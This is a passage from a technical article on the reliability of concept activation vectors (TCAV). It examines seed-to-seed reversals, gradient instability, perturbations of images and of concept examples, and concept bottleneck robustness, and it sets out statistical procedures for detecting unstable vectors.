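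Under this rule, one copy with a significant result in the opposite direction is enough for a reversal, while replication requires all five copies to agree. If each test gave a false result in a particular direction 2.5% of the time, at least one of the four new copies would contradict the reference by chance in about 10% of cases. But all four reversals have at least two contradicting copies, which would happen by chance in only about 0.4% of cases. Two of the reversals have three contradicting copies, though Jennah and colleagues mention only one such combination. The choice of reference copy also matters little, since each of these four combinations has significant results in both directions.

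The size of the reversals is less clear, because the published results for the five copies give only signs, not scores. With 200 vectors in each group, even a small difference becomes significant. If the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.53 for the concept and 0.50 for the random vectors would be clearly significant. One copy might score 0.53 and another 0.47, and the study would count this as a reversal just as it would a change from 0.9 to 0.1.

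Some of the reversals may also have a common cause. At the middle depth, irregular timing and ectopic beats both have a minus sign for seeds 42 and 123 and a plus sign for the other three. The two concepts overlap because ectopic beats disturb the timing of the heartbeat, so the study may have measured one difference between the networks twice.

Five copies are enough to show that reversals occur but not to estimate how often. Even if all five agree, up to 45% of further copies could disagree (at 95% confidence). Reducing this limit to 5% would take 59 copies that all agree. The study also covers only one design and one task, and its input is a one-dimensional signal instead of an image, so we can't apply its share of reversals to image classifiers.

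The study handles extraction variation well because each sign summarises 200 vectors from different samples. A single unlucky draw of examples therefore cannot explain a reversal. Most of the disagreement must come from differences between the trained copies, or from how the method responds to those differences.

### Is the method unreliable, or do the networks differ?

A reversal in the TCAV score can correctly reflect a difference in how two equally accurate networks use a concept. Networks trained on the same data need not use the same evidence. For example, one detector could recognise atrial fibrillation mainly from the timing of the beats and another mainly from the shape of the trace. The pink-square networks show that two networks can have the same accuracy and depend on different things, although Kondapaneni and colleagues had to change the training data to produce this difference.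 In the heart study, only one AUC is available for the five copies, so we do not know whether they were equally accurate.

Alternatively, the copies may work in much the same way, with the method giving a misleading sign for some of them. One result in the reference copy supports this. Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, yet at the middle depth the vector for irregular timing appeared to count against the diagnosis, even when the examples included windows with atrial fibrillation. A network that treated irregular timing as evidence against the disorder probably could not detect it so accurately. The sign also changed from plus to minus and back to plus across the three depths of this network. Differences in scale could contribute too, since Jennah and colleagues used logistic regression and do not mention first scaling the units to the same spread.

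Editing the input would be the most direct way to decide between these explanations. A researcher could take a normal recording, shift some heartbeats to make the timing irregular, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how the atrial fibrillation score changes in each of the five copies of the network. If the score rises in all five while the TCAV results have different signs, the method is at fault. If the score rises in some copies and falls in others, and the TCAV signs match those changes, the copies themselves differ. The edited recordings would have to look natural, because networks can react unpredictably to unusual inputs.

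Researchers can find some faults without retraining or editing anything. If they rescale the units of one network so that all its class scores stay the same, any change in the TCAV result is an error of the method. They could then refit the vectors by difference of means, which rescaling does not affect, and check whether the reversals between copies remain. If the reversals disappeared, the classifier fit would be the likely cause. If they remained, scale could not be the explanation, but the vectors might still include other features that happen to occur with the concept.

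Planting a concept in the training data would let researchers check TCAV against a known answer across many seeds. Suppose a researcher trains 20 copies of a network on photographs in which a pink square helps identify one species, and confirms that removing the square lowers that species' score in every copy. The TCAV score for "pink square" should then be high in all 20, and the share of copies with a low score would be the method's error rate for this concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained one network on each version of their data, so their experiment shows that a comparison can detect a known difference, but not how often it would find one that does not exist.

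How much it matters which explanation is right depends on the user. An inspector who approves one trained network needs a correct result for that network, even if another copy uses the concept differently. A manufacturer that claims its design and training data produce detectors that rely on irregular timing needs the result to hold across seeds. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every few months, the inspector has to repeat the concept analysis for each new version, even if its accuracy has not changed.

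## How do tiny changes to images alter concept results?

A change that nobody can see in an image can alter a concept result even when the network stays the same. It can take effect in three places:

- If someone changes the image under test, its activations move, and so does its concept score, which is the output $v\cdot a(x)+b$ of the concept classifier. A zebra photograph may then no longer count as striped.
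- The same change can alter the gradient of the class score, and therefore the concept sensitivity, even if the concept score hardly moves.
- If someone changes the concept examples, the vector itself moves, which affects the results for every image tested with it.

*ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on auditing several concepts at once, lists causes of unstable concept scores, including small changes to the concept examples and adversarial changes to the inputs (changes chosen to mislead the network). How much harm a change does depends mainly on whether the pixel shifts are random or coordinated.

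### Random shifts cancel, coordinated shifts add up

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the concept score with respect to input $j$, where an input is one colour value of one pixel. If each input moves by a small amount $d_j$, the concept score changes by approximately

$$\Delta\approx\sum_j g_j d_j .$$

Suppose no input may move by more than $e$. Each term is then at most $e|g_j|$, and it reaches this value if the input moves by the full $e$ in the direction that its gradient favours. The largest possible change is therefore

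$$\Delta_{\max}=e\sum_j|g_j| .$$

If each input instead moves up or down by $e$ at the toss of a coin, the terms mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\Delta_{\text{random}}=e\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}.$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If, for illustration, every gradient had size 0.001 and $e$ were 2/255 (two steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale), the largest change in the concept score would be 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 1.18. Random shifts of the same size would typically change the score by about 0.003, which is 388 times less.

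If the concept classifier is a logistic regression and the image has a concept score of 0.8, the estimated probability of stripes is 69%. The worst change lowers the score to −0.38 and the probability to 41%, so the classifier no longer labels the image as striped. Random noise leaves the probability at 69%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the same calculation for a linear model. If each of $n$ inputs can change by at most $e$ and the average weight has size $m$, the largest change in the output is $emn$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The typical change from random noise grows only with the square root of $n$. The gap between the largest and typical changes is smaller if few pixels matter. If just 1,505 of the inputs had nonzero gradients, each of size 0.1, the largest change would still be 1.18, but random noise would typically cause a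 change of 0.03.

Coordinated shifts can be accidental. If all the gradients in the example are positive, brightening the whole picture by 2/255 produces the full change of 1.18. Real gradients have mixed signs, so a uniform change in brightness would normally have less effect, but it could still have far more than independent noise. A test with random noise can therefore miss the effect of a different camera setting.

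The formula is exact only if the concept score changes linearly with the inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave significantly non-linearly even within a small distance of an image, and more so in adversarial directions than in random ones. 1.18 is therefore an estimate, and the true maximum could be higher or lower. Running the network on the changed image measures the actual effect of that change, but another change might have a larger effect.

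Kim and colleagues ran a small test of how the TCAV method responds to adversarial images. They altered random noise and a photograph of something other than a zebra so that the network classified both as zebras. The changes to the photograph were imperceptible. The distribution of TCAV scores for these images differed from the usual one for zebras. They suggested that such a difference could serve as an alarm, but warned that it might not be enough for a defence. Their changes targeted only the predicted class, so the test does not show that the alarm would work against an attacker who also tried to make the concept scores look normal.

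### The gradient can jump while the score barely moves

The step that replaces negative numbers with zero puts kinks in the class score of many convolutional networks. Consider an invented network in which the zebra score depends on one activation $a$:

$$h(a)=2a-3\max(0,\,a-3).$$

The zebra score rises with slope 2 until $a$ reaches 3, then falls with slope −1. Suppose a photograph has an activation of 2.95, and a copy that looks identical has 3.05. Their zebra scores are 5.90 and 5.95. But if the concept vector points towards higher $a$, the concept sensitivity is 2 for the original and −1 for the copy, so the concept appears to favour the class in one image and count against it in the other. A TCAV score is the share of images with positive sensitivity, so the original adds to it and the copy does not. Schnoor and colleagues regard this abrupt step as a fundamental flaw of the score.

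The larger reference sets that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for a steadier vector do not help here, because the kink affects the gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad for this kind of problem. An analyst makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages their gradients. They used it for maps of important pixels, but the same average works for concept sensitivity:

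$$S_{\text{smooth}}(x)=v\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla h_k\bigl(a(x+\varepsilon_i)\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$. If the noise makes the activation in the example vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 54% of the copies of the original fall below the kink and 46% above it. The smoothed sensitivity is 0.54 × 2 − 0.46 × 1 = 0.62. For the nearly identical photograph it is 0.38. The two values now have the same sign.

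Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement from averaging more than 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map for an image is. Noise of 10% has a standard deviation of about 25 brightness steps, which is clearly visible as grain. The smoothed gradient therefore averages over a much wider range of images than those a person could not tell from the original.

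### Raw and smoothed gradients in two networks

Mikriukov and colleagues measured how much smoothing changes concept sensitivity in ResNet50 and YOLOv5s, using 50 copies per image and 10% noise. They kept the three concepts per network from their 15-run experiment. For ResNet50, they tested 500 images, which gives 1,500 sensitivities in each layer. For YOLOv5s, they tested 712 detected people, which gives 2,136.

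They recorded how often the raw and smoothed sensitivities had the same sign, and how far apart the values were:

$$\text{deviation}=\frac{\sum|S_{\text{raw}}-S_{\text{smooth}}|}{\sum|S_{\text{raw}}|}.$$

The table gives the results for ResNet50. The shares of changed signs come from the published counts.

| Layer tested | Pooled: deviation | Pooled: changed signs | Full: deviation | Full: changed signs |
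|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 7.5% | 31.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 3.7% | 17.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 4.3% | 19.5% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 4.3% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 3.2% | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

At least 90% of the signs agreed in every layer of both networks, and Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that unstable gradients have a minimal effect on concept analysis. The deviation is larger in early layers because the gradient passes back through more of the network, and so through more kinks. In YOLOv5s, the deviation ranged from 10.9% to 30.6% and was still about 14% in the last layer tested.

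The near-perfect agreement in ResNet50's last layer is weak evidence about the effect of noise. In that layer, exactly 500 sensitivities were positive and 1,000 were negative, as we would expect if one concept was positive for all 500 images and the other two were negative for all of them. The path from that layer to the class score is almost linear, so noise hardly changes the gradient.

Changed signs also matter less for a class than for a single image. With full vectors in the first layer, smoothing turned 80 negative sensitivities positive and 66 positive ones negative. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of positive sensitivities rose only from 48.9% to 49.8%. But the published counts combine the three concepts, so the TCAV score of one concept could have changed more. The cancellation doesn't help an inspector who wants to explain a single detection, and for that purpose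 a wrong sign in one case out of ten is a serious error rate.

The experiment does not show how much a deliberately chosen perturbation could change the sensitivity, because it compares the gradient at an image with an average over random noise, which will almost never produce the most harmful combination of shifts. A worst-case test would search for that combination within a limit such as 2/255 and count how many signs it could change. The experiment also does not directly measure the effect of small random changes, because the noise was visible. Measuring that would require comparing the raw sensitivities of an image and a copy with noise too faint to see.

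The smoothed gradient is also an imperfect reference for judging the raw one. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise can push pixels outside the valid range. For example, half of the noisy copies of a white pixel would be brighter than white. The paper finds that these invalid values add their own noise to the smoothed gradient, with a share of up to 12.6%. Some of the deviation that Mikriukov and colleagues measured may therefore come from the smoothing.

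Smoothing with 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend smoothing for early layers of large networks, where the deviation is greatest.

### Taking a step along the vector

Instead of averaging gradients, an analyst can avoid them. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, move an image's activations a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the concept vector and measure the change in the probability $p_k$ of the class:

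$$s(x)=p_k\!\left(a(x)+\alpha\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)-p_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr).$$

Mikriukov and colleagues describe this method as an average over steps of different sizes, but Pfau and colleagues' formula has a single step, and they set $\alpha$ to 10 in their experiments.

In the example with the kink, a step of 1 changes the zebra score by −0.85 for the original photograph and by −1.00 for its near-identical copy. Like smoothing, a finite step gives similar results for the two images, but with the opposite sign. Smoothing gave positive values because it averages the slopes on both sides of the image, while the step measures only the effect of increasing the concept. Both results are stable, so an analyst has to decide which of these two quantities matters.

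Pfau and colleagues tested their measure against a known effect. They trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue, raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which they call "nearly imperceptible", and recorded how the prediction changed. A good measure of concept sensitivity should rank the images in the same order as these changes in prediction.

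In an early layer, the rank correlation was 0.85 for the finite step and −0.09 for the gradient-based sensitivity, which was no better than guessing. The gradient did better in later layers. The table shows how often each measure ordered two images correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Layer, from early to late | Finite step | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
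| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's non-linearity, which a gradient cannot capture. Their own results for different step sizes make this doubtful. A step of 0.1, a hundredth of their usual size, still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly in the early layer. The average effect also grew in proportion to the step, as it would in a linear network, from 0.00002 for a step of 0.1 to 0.002 for a step of 10.

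The gain may come partly from the two methods measuring different quantities. The finite step gives a change in class probability, whereas one of the paper's comparisons describes the gradient-based measure as a cosine similarity. A cosine ignores the gradient's length, so it cannot distinguish an image whose prediction reacts strongly to contrast from one whose prediction reacts weakly in the same direction. A fairer comparison would use the dot product of the vector and the gradient of the class probability, without dividing by the gradient's length.

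The finite step also depends on a good concept vector. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, it ordered only 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 53% for the gradient. Pfau and colleagues found that changing the texture moved the activations of different images in different directions, so no single vector could describe the change well.

### Changes to the concept examples

Perturbing one test image affects one result, but perturbing the concept examples can affect all of them. Difference of means shows how. If the activations of concept example $i$ shift by $d_i$ and the reference examples stay the same, the vector changes by the average shift:

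$$\Delta v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i .$$

Suppose the shifts are independent, have mean zero and have a typical length of $s$. The average of $n$ shifts then has a typical length of $s/\sqrt n$, or about $0.14s$ for 50 examples. If all 50 examples instead shift by the same $d$, the average shift is also $d$, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

The table applies this to an invented vector of length 10 and shifts of length 2. The angles are for shifts at right angles to the vector.

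| Shift in activations | Turn with 50 examples | Turn with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each concept example | 1.6° | 0.5° |
| The same for every concept example | 11.3° | 11.3° |
| The same for every concept and reference example | 0° | 0° |

A shared shift can easily arise by accident. An analyst might download heavily compressed striped pictures from a website and take the reference photographs from a dataset that stores them at higher quality. The compression may be invisible, but it affects all the striped pictures in similar ways, so the vector for "stripes" will partly represent compression. Collecting more pictures from the same website does not help. Repeating the fit will not reveal the problem, because every run contains the same shift.

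The last row of the table suggests that resizing, compressing and storing both sets of images in the same way is a simple precaution. In a real network, this cancels the effects of processing only approximately, since the same compression can move the activations of a striped picture and a landscape differently.

*A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies concept vectors to networks that predict where species live. It uses difference of means partly because this method is less sensitive to noise in the concept examples. The calculation supports this for independent noise, but not for a shift that the examples share. An SVM can be more sensitive even to independent noise, because a single outlier can change its vector's direction a lot.

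Deliberate changes are the most dangerous kind because whoever makes them can coordinate them across images. Brown and Kvinge (*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, 2022) and Schnoor and colleagues have shown that tampering with the data used to fit a concept vector can change which concepts appear important to a class. Inspectors should therefore check where example images came from before accepting them from the company whose network they are inspecting. Fitting the vector on perturbed examples may also offer some protection.

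### Do concept bottlenecks resist small changes?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a value for each named concept, such as "curved beak", and then computes the class from these values alone. Some versions use concept vectors to obtain the values. A person can read and correct the values, but a perturbation that changes them can also change the class.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting earlier findings on whether bottleneck models are more robust than ordinary ones. One set of experiments found that bottleneck models stayed more accurate under weak to moderate attacks. Another found that their predicted concepts were fragile and gave attackers an additional target.

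Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with a bottleneck version on pictures from an image generator. They made small random changes to the generator's input, which alter the whole picture gradually, and switched individual concepts on or off before the generator produced the picture. On pictures of birds, the bottleneck model changed its predicted class more often than the ordinary model at every strength of change they tested, but after they corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference was significant only when they switched five concepts at once. On a simpler task with ten classes, both models almost never changed their predicted class.

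When changes were chosen to do the most damage, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary one to changes in the generator's input but less robust to changes in the concepts. The number of concepts also mattered, but not in a consistent direction. On the simpler task, under the largest concept changes, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly less often than the ordinary one with 27 concepts (9.29% against 9.42%) and slightly more often with 36 (3.11% against 2.65%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck moves a network's weak points instead of removing them. Switching a concept usually changes a picture visibly, and they note that their tests do not replace tests on pixels.

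Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, claims a much larger improvement from a training method called SPECTRA. The method concerns the last step of the model, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of the concept values. For an image that the model assigns to class $y$, the smallest change in the concept values that would make class $t$ win is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\text{lead of class } y \text{ over class } t}{\lVert w_y-w_t\rVert},$$

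where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the weights of the two classes. If the lead is 0.6 and the weights differ by a vector of length 1.5, the concept values have to move by 0.4. The smallest such distance over all the other classes shows how easily the image can change class. SPECTRA adds a term to the training loss that rewards large distances, with a strength $\lambda$.

Sridhar tested the method on 15 species of birds with 312 concepts:

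| Strength $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

The paper's summary reports that the distance increased from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy fell by no more than 2.2%, but the table shows that these figures come from different models. The model with a distance of 4,250 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the model that lost 2 points had a distance of 14.3.

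The largest distances are also impossible. Each of the 312 concept values lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If an image were 4,250 away from the nearest other class, no possible concept values could change its class, so the model would assign every bird to the same class and its accuracy would be around 7%, not 61.6%. Even 14.3 is too high for a typical image that the model classifies correctly. If two images belong to different classes, their distances to the boundary cannot add up to more than the distance between them, so the average can be at most about 8.8.

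The formula may explain the inflated numbers. Sridhar adds a small constant to the lead so that the new class scores strictly higher. With a lead of 0.5, a constant of 0.01 and weights that differ by 1, the formula gives a distance of (0.5 + 0.01)/1 = 0.51. If training makes all the weights and offsets a thousand times smaller, every image keeps its class and the true distance stays at 0.5, but the formula gives (0.0005 + 0.01)/0.001 = 10.5. Training with a term that favours large values of this formula could therefore increase them just by shrinking the weights. This is a guess, because the published results do not include the size of the weights.

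A large distance between concept values would not guarantee safety against pixel changes either. Sridhar proves that the pixels must move by at least $\rho/L$ to cross a distance of $\rho$, where $L$ is the most that the concept values can change per unit of change in the image, but gives no measured value of $L$. If the true distance were 5 and $L$ were 100, the guarantee would cover pixel changes with a total length of up to 0.05. Changing each of the 150,528 inputs by 2/255 is hard to see, but the change has a total length of 3.0. The paper shows two altered images on which the hardened model kept its answer, which is little evidence of how it behaves across many images. In one of them, inputs could move by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps if they run from 0 to 1.

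Nobody seems to have independently checked the gain so far, and Zhang and colleagues, who published four months later, did not test the method. A useful check would be to take a standard and a hardened model with similar accuracy, search for the most harmful pixel changes of at most 2/255 on several hundred new images, and count how many images keep their class and their concept values.

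## How can an unstable concept vector be detected?

To detect an unstable concept vector, an analyst has to produce the vector several times and compare the results. A single fit does not show whether the vector is stable, even if it separates the concept well. The runs can differ in the vector's direction, the image scores, or the vector's apparent effect on a class. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others, so the analyst has to check the one that matters for the intended use.

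### A test procedure

The steps run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Repeat the extraction with new concept examples, new reference examples and a new seed each time. Mikriukov and colleagues settled on 15 runs as a compromise with computing time. Changing everything at once shows the total extraction variation, and changing only the seed or only the images helps to find its cause. Repetition cannot reveal an error that all runs share, such as grass in every striped picture.
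2. Compare the directions by computing the cosine for every pair of runs. A low cosine shows that the vectors differ, but not whether the difference affects any result.
3. Compare the scores on held-out images that no run used for fitting. This shows whether the vectors pick out the same images and, if the images have labels, whether they detect the concept. It does not show whether the network uses the concept.
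4. Compare the sign of the effect on the class. The analyst computes every class image's concept sensitivity with each vector and counts how many signs change between runs. Agreement at one layer does not settle the matter. In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for "striped" that were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. A layer near the end suggested that stripes favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers suggested no effect.
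5. Perturb the images. The analyst refits the vector with the same images and seed after a change too small to see, such as slightly stronger compression. In a separate test, the analyst perturbs the class images and recomputes their sensitivities. Since nothing else differs, any change in the result comes from the perturbation. A pass covers only the perturbations tried, and random noise is a poor substitute for a deliberately chosen one.
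6. Retrain the network if the claim is about more than one trained copy. Several vectors per copy are necessary to tell retraining variation from extraction variation. This step can expose reversals like those in the heart-rhythm detector, but not whether the copies really differ or the method is at fault. An inspector who approves one fixed network can skip it.

### How to read a cosine

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt d$. That is about 0.022 for a pooled vector with 2,048 entries, and 0.001 for a full vector with 802,816 entries (256 channels on a 56-by-56 grid). A cosine of 0.6 is therefore 27 times the chance level in the smaller space and over 500 times in the larger one. But two vectors with that cosine are still 53 degrees apart, so a step of length 10 along one moves 6 along the other and 8 at right angles to it.

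The chance level is often higher than $1/\sqrt d$, because that formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. Vectors fitted to random photographs tend towards the directions in which activations vary most. If the layer's variances along its principal axes are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, two difference-of-means vectors fitted to separate sets of random photographs have a cosine of typical size

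$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}}{\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With 2,048 equal variances this gives 0.022 again. If ten of the variances are 100 times as large as the others, it gives 0.105.

Reusing the concept examples raises the chance level much further. Suppose an analyst fills the "concept" folder with $n$ random photographs, keeps them for every run, and draws $N$ new reference photographs each time. The difference-of-means vectors have no meaning, but they all contain the same concept mean. If $s^2$ is the total variance of the photographs' activations, the shared part contributes $s^2/n$ to the expected dot product of two runs, and each vector has an expected squared length of $s^2/n+s^2/N$. Dividing gives

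$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n+s^2/N}=\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

The expected cosine is 0.5 with 50 "concept" photographs and 50 reference photographs, but 0.91 with 500 reference photographs, which is about as high as the consistency of good pooled vectors. The fake concept would still be detectable from its scores on held-out images, where its classifier would do no better than chance. Separability times consistency is therefore a safer summary than consistency alone.

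An analyst can measure the chance level directly by repeating the whole procedure with random photographs in place of the concept examples. Another option is to split the real concept and reference examples into halves and fit one vector to each half. The two fits share no images, so for a meaningless concept the expected cosine is about zero. Halving both sets doubles the noise variance, so a cosine of $c$ between the halves predicts a cosine of about

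$$\frac{2c}{1+c}$$

between two independent fits of the original size. A cosine of 0.80 between the halves, for example, predicts 0.89.

The 105 pairs from 15 runs are not independent measurements, because each run appears in 14 of them. Suppose 14 runs have a cosine of 0.95 with one another and the fifteenth has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them. The mean over all pairs is 0.86, which looks like mild disagreement among all the runs. Listing each run's mean cosine with the others would show that only one run differs from the rest.

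The overlap between pairs also makes the mean less certain than it would be with 105 independent values. If the cosines vary because some runs are noisier than others, the standard error of the mean can be about 3.7 times what we would calculate for independent values. An analyst can check this by leaving out one run at a time and seeing how far the mean moves.

### Why direction and behaviour can disagree

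Suppose a layer has two channels and the activations vary only along the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, yet they rank the images in the same order, because for each vector the second channel adds the same constant to every image's score. If the gradient of the class score is (0, 1), however, the concept sensitivities are 1 and −1. An analyst using the first vector would conclude that the concept favours the class, and one using the second would conclude that it counts against the class.

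To measure agreement between scores, we can weight the cosine by the covariance matrix $C$ of the activations on held-out images:

$$\cos_C(v_1,v_2)=\frac{v_1^\top C\,v_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^\top C\,v_1)(v_2^\top C\,v_2)}}.$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores $v_1\cdot a$ and $v_2\cdot a$. In the example, $C$ has a positive first entry and zeros elsewhere, so the weighted cosine is 1. An analyst can correlate the two lists of scores without building $C$, which would have over 600 billion entries for a full vector of the size above.

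Two vectors can also point in nearly the same direction but score images differently. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. If the second channel's standard deviation is 20 times the first's and the channels are uncorrelated, the two vectors' scores have a correlation of −0.6, so they tend to rank images in opposite orders. Both vectors still give the same sensitivity for a gradient of (1, 0).

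The correlation depends on which held-out images are used. Suppose half of them show stripes, and the striped images score 1 on each vector and the others −1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The correlation is then 0.8 over all the images but zero over the striped images alone. Someone who wants to sort zebra photographs by how striped they are should therefore compute the correlation on zebra photographs. The correlation also ignores the classifier's offset, so an analyst who needs yes-or-no labels should count how many labels differ.

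The same formula works for concept sensitivity if we replace $C$ with the average of $gg^\top$ over the class images, where $g$ is an image's gradient. In the first example this gives −1, as it should for two vectors with opposite effects.

An analyst can also use scores and sensitivities to compare retrained copies of a network. The cosine between the copies' concept vectors means little because the order of the channels can differ, but each copy gives one number per image, and the analyst can correlate these numbers regardless of channel order.

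The kind of agreement needed depends on how the vector will be used. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend aiming for a stable direction if the vector will be used to reduce a bias or steer a network, because these uses change the activations along the vector. Searching for images that show a concept requires stable scores. Ranking concepts by their importance to a class requires stable TCAV scores, which depend on the signs of the sensitivities.

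### What the TCAV significance test shows

Kim and colleagues designed their test to catch meaningless vectors. They keep the same concept examples and fit a new vector against a new batch of random images each time, typically 500 times. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, and halve the usual significance level to correct for multiple testing.

Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of random vectors instead. They fit 30 vectors to the same concept examples with different random reference sets, and fit the random vectors to pairs of random sets. They call a concept meaningful if Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gives a p-value below 0.01. This comparison accounts for layers in which the random vectors' scores do not average exactly 0.5.

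Both versions test a mean, so a concept can pass even if its score varies widely between runs. Suppose 500 runs have a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so the mean is 3.4 standard errors above 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.001. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, 44% of single runs fall below 0.5. Adding runs makes the test easier to pass without making any one vector more stable. A concept whose score is always between 0.49 and 0.51 may fail the test, even though its score hardly varies.

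A fake concept can also pass the significance test, because its examples stay the same in every run. For example, the folder of 50 random photographs could be compared with 50 new reference photographs in each run, using a difference-of-means vector. If only a linear step separates the layer from the class score, each run's TCAV score is 0 or 1. The folder's mean differs slightly by chance from the mean of all photographs, and this difference is the same in every run. Under a normal approximation, the share of runs with a score of 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% across such folders. With 500 runs, any share outside about 45–55% is significant at the 0.025 level, so roughly 90% of such folders would pass.

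Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers. In earlier layers, the gradients differ between images, which should bring a fake concept's mean score closer to 0.5, but with 500 runs even a small difference from 0.5 is statistically significant. Comparing with random vectors does not remove the problem, because those vectors come from many folders, while the concept's vectors all come from one.

A stricter test would use 19 fake concepts, each with its own fixed folder of random photographs. If the real concept is no different from the fakes, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its mean score will be the furthest from the average score of random vectors. This test takes about 20 times as many fits.

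A plausible and repeatable TCAV score is not enough to rule out an unstable concept vector. In the melanoma network, the classifiers for medical concepts were little better than guessing when the reference images were random. Yet many of these concepts had consistent TCAV scores across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. All the vectors for a concept shared the same examples, which may explain some of the consistency.

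A vector's score can also come from a different concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. "Red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. The vector for "red" partly represented triangles, and more runs would not have corrected this.

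### Setting a threshold

No published cut-off for consistency seems to be justified in a way that would carry over to other uses. Mikriukov and colleagues warn against unstable vectors but do not say what level of consistency is too low. Wenkmann and Garreau advise choosing the number of reference images to reach a target stability, but leave the target to the user. They add that such numbers need recalibrating for each network, layer and implementation. The cosine of 0.7 used to match dictionary directions is a convention.

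In their experiments on ImageNet and on coloured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues focused on vectors with at least 90% test accuracy, because they wanted concepts that the layer clearly represented. This threshold sets a minimum for separability, but vectors that met it still gave contradictory results in different layers. Their p-value threshold of 0.01 limits false positives in a single test, but an analyst who tests 16 concepts on 6 classes runs 96 tests per layer and should expect about one false positive even if no concept has any effect.

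A user can instead decide how much error is acceptable and work out the threshold from that. The table gives three examples.

| Use | Acceptable error | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving activations along the vector | Sideways movement of at most 10% of the step | Cosine of at least 0.995 |
| Labelling images as striped or not | Two runs disagree on at most 5% of images | Score correlation of at least 0.988 |
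| Stating whether a concept favours a class | At most 5% of runs give the opposite answer | 59 independent runs that all agree |

The first requirement follows from geometry, since a cosine of $c$ leaves a sideways share of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The second assumes normally distributed scores and a boundary at their mean. Two runs whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$ then disagree on a share $\arccos(\rho)/180°$ of the images, which is 10% for a correlation of 0.95. If a clear gap separates the striped images from the others, fewer images lie near the boundary and a lower correlation is enough. The third is a 95% confidence limit, so even if fifteen runs all agree, the result is still compatible with up to 18% of further runs disagreeing.

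Few analysts have enough concept examples for 59 independent runs, and drawing repeatedly from the same folder does not make runs independent. Schnoor and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only one fit and an estimate of the vector's covariance. They divide an image's concept sensitivity $S$ by its standard deviation $\tau$, the amount by which it would vary if someone drew new examples and refitted the vector. If the errors are normal and positive and negative effects are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true sensitivity is positive is

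$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right).$$

For a difference-of-means vector, the covariance formula given earlier leads to

$$\tau^2=\frac{\text{variance of } g\cdot a \text{ over concept examples}}{n}+\frac{\text{variance of } g\cdot a \text{ over reference examples}}{N},$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the image under test. Suppose the two variances are 4 and 9, with 50 concept examples and 500 reference examples. Then $\tau^2$ is 0.08 + 0.018 = 0.098 and $\tau$ is 0.31. An image with a sensitivity of 0.2 has a 74% probability of a positive effect. Schnoor and colleagues warn against using the spread of sensitivities across images in place of $\tau$, because images can differ widely even if the vector is known exactly.

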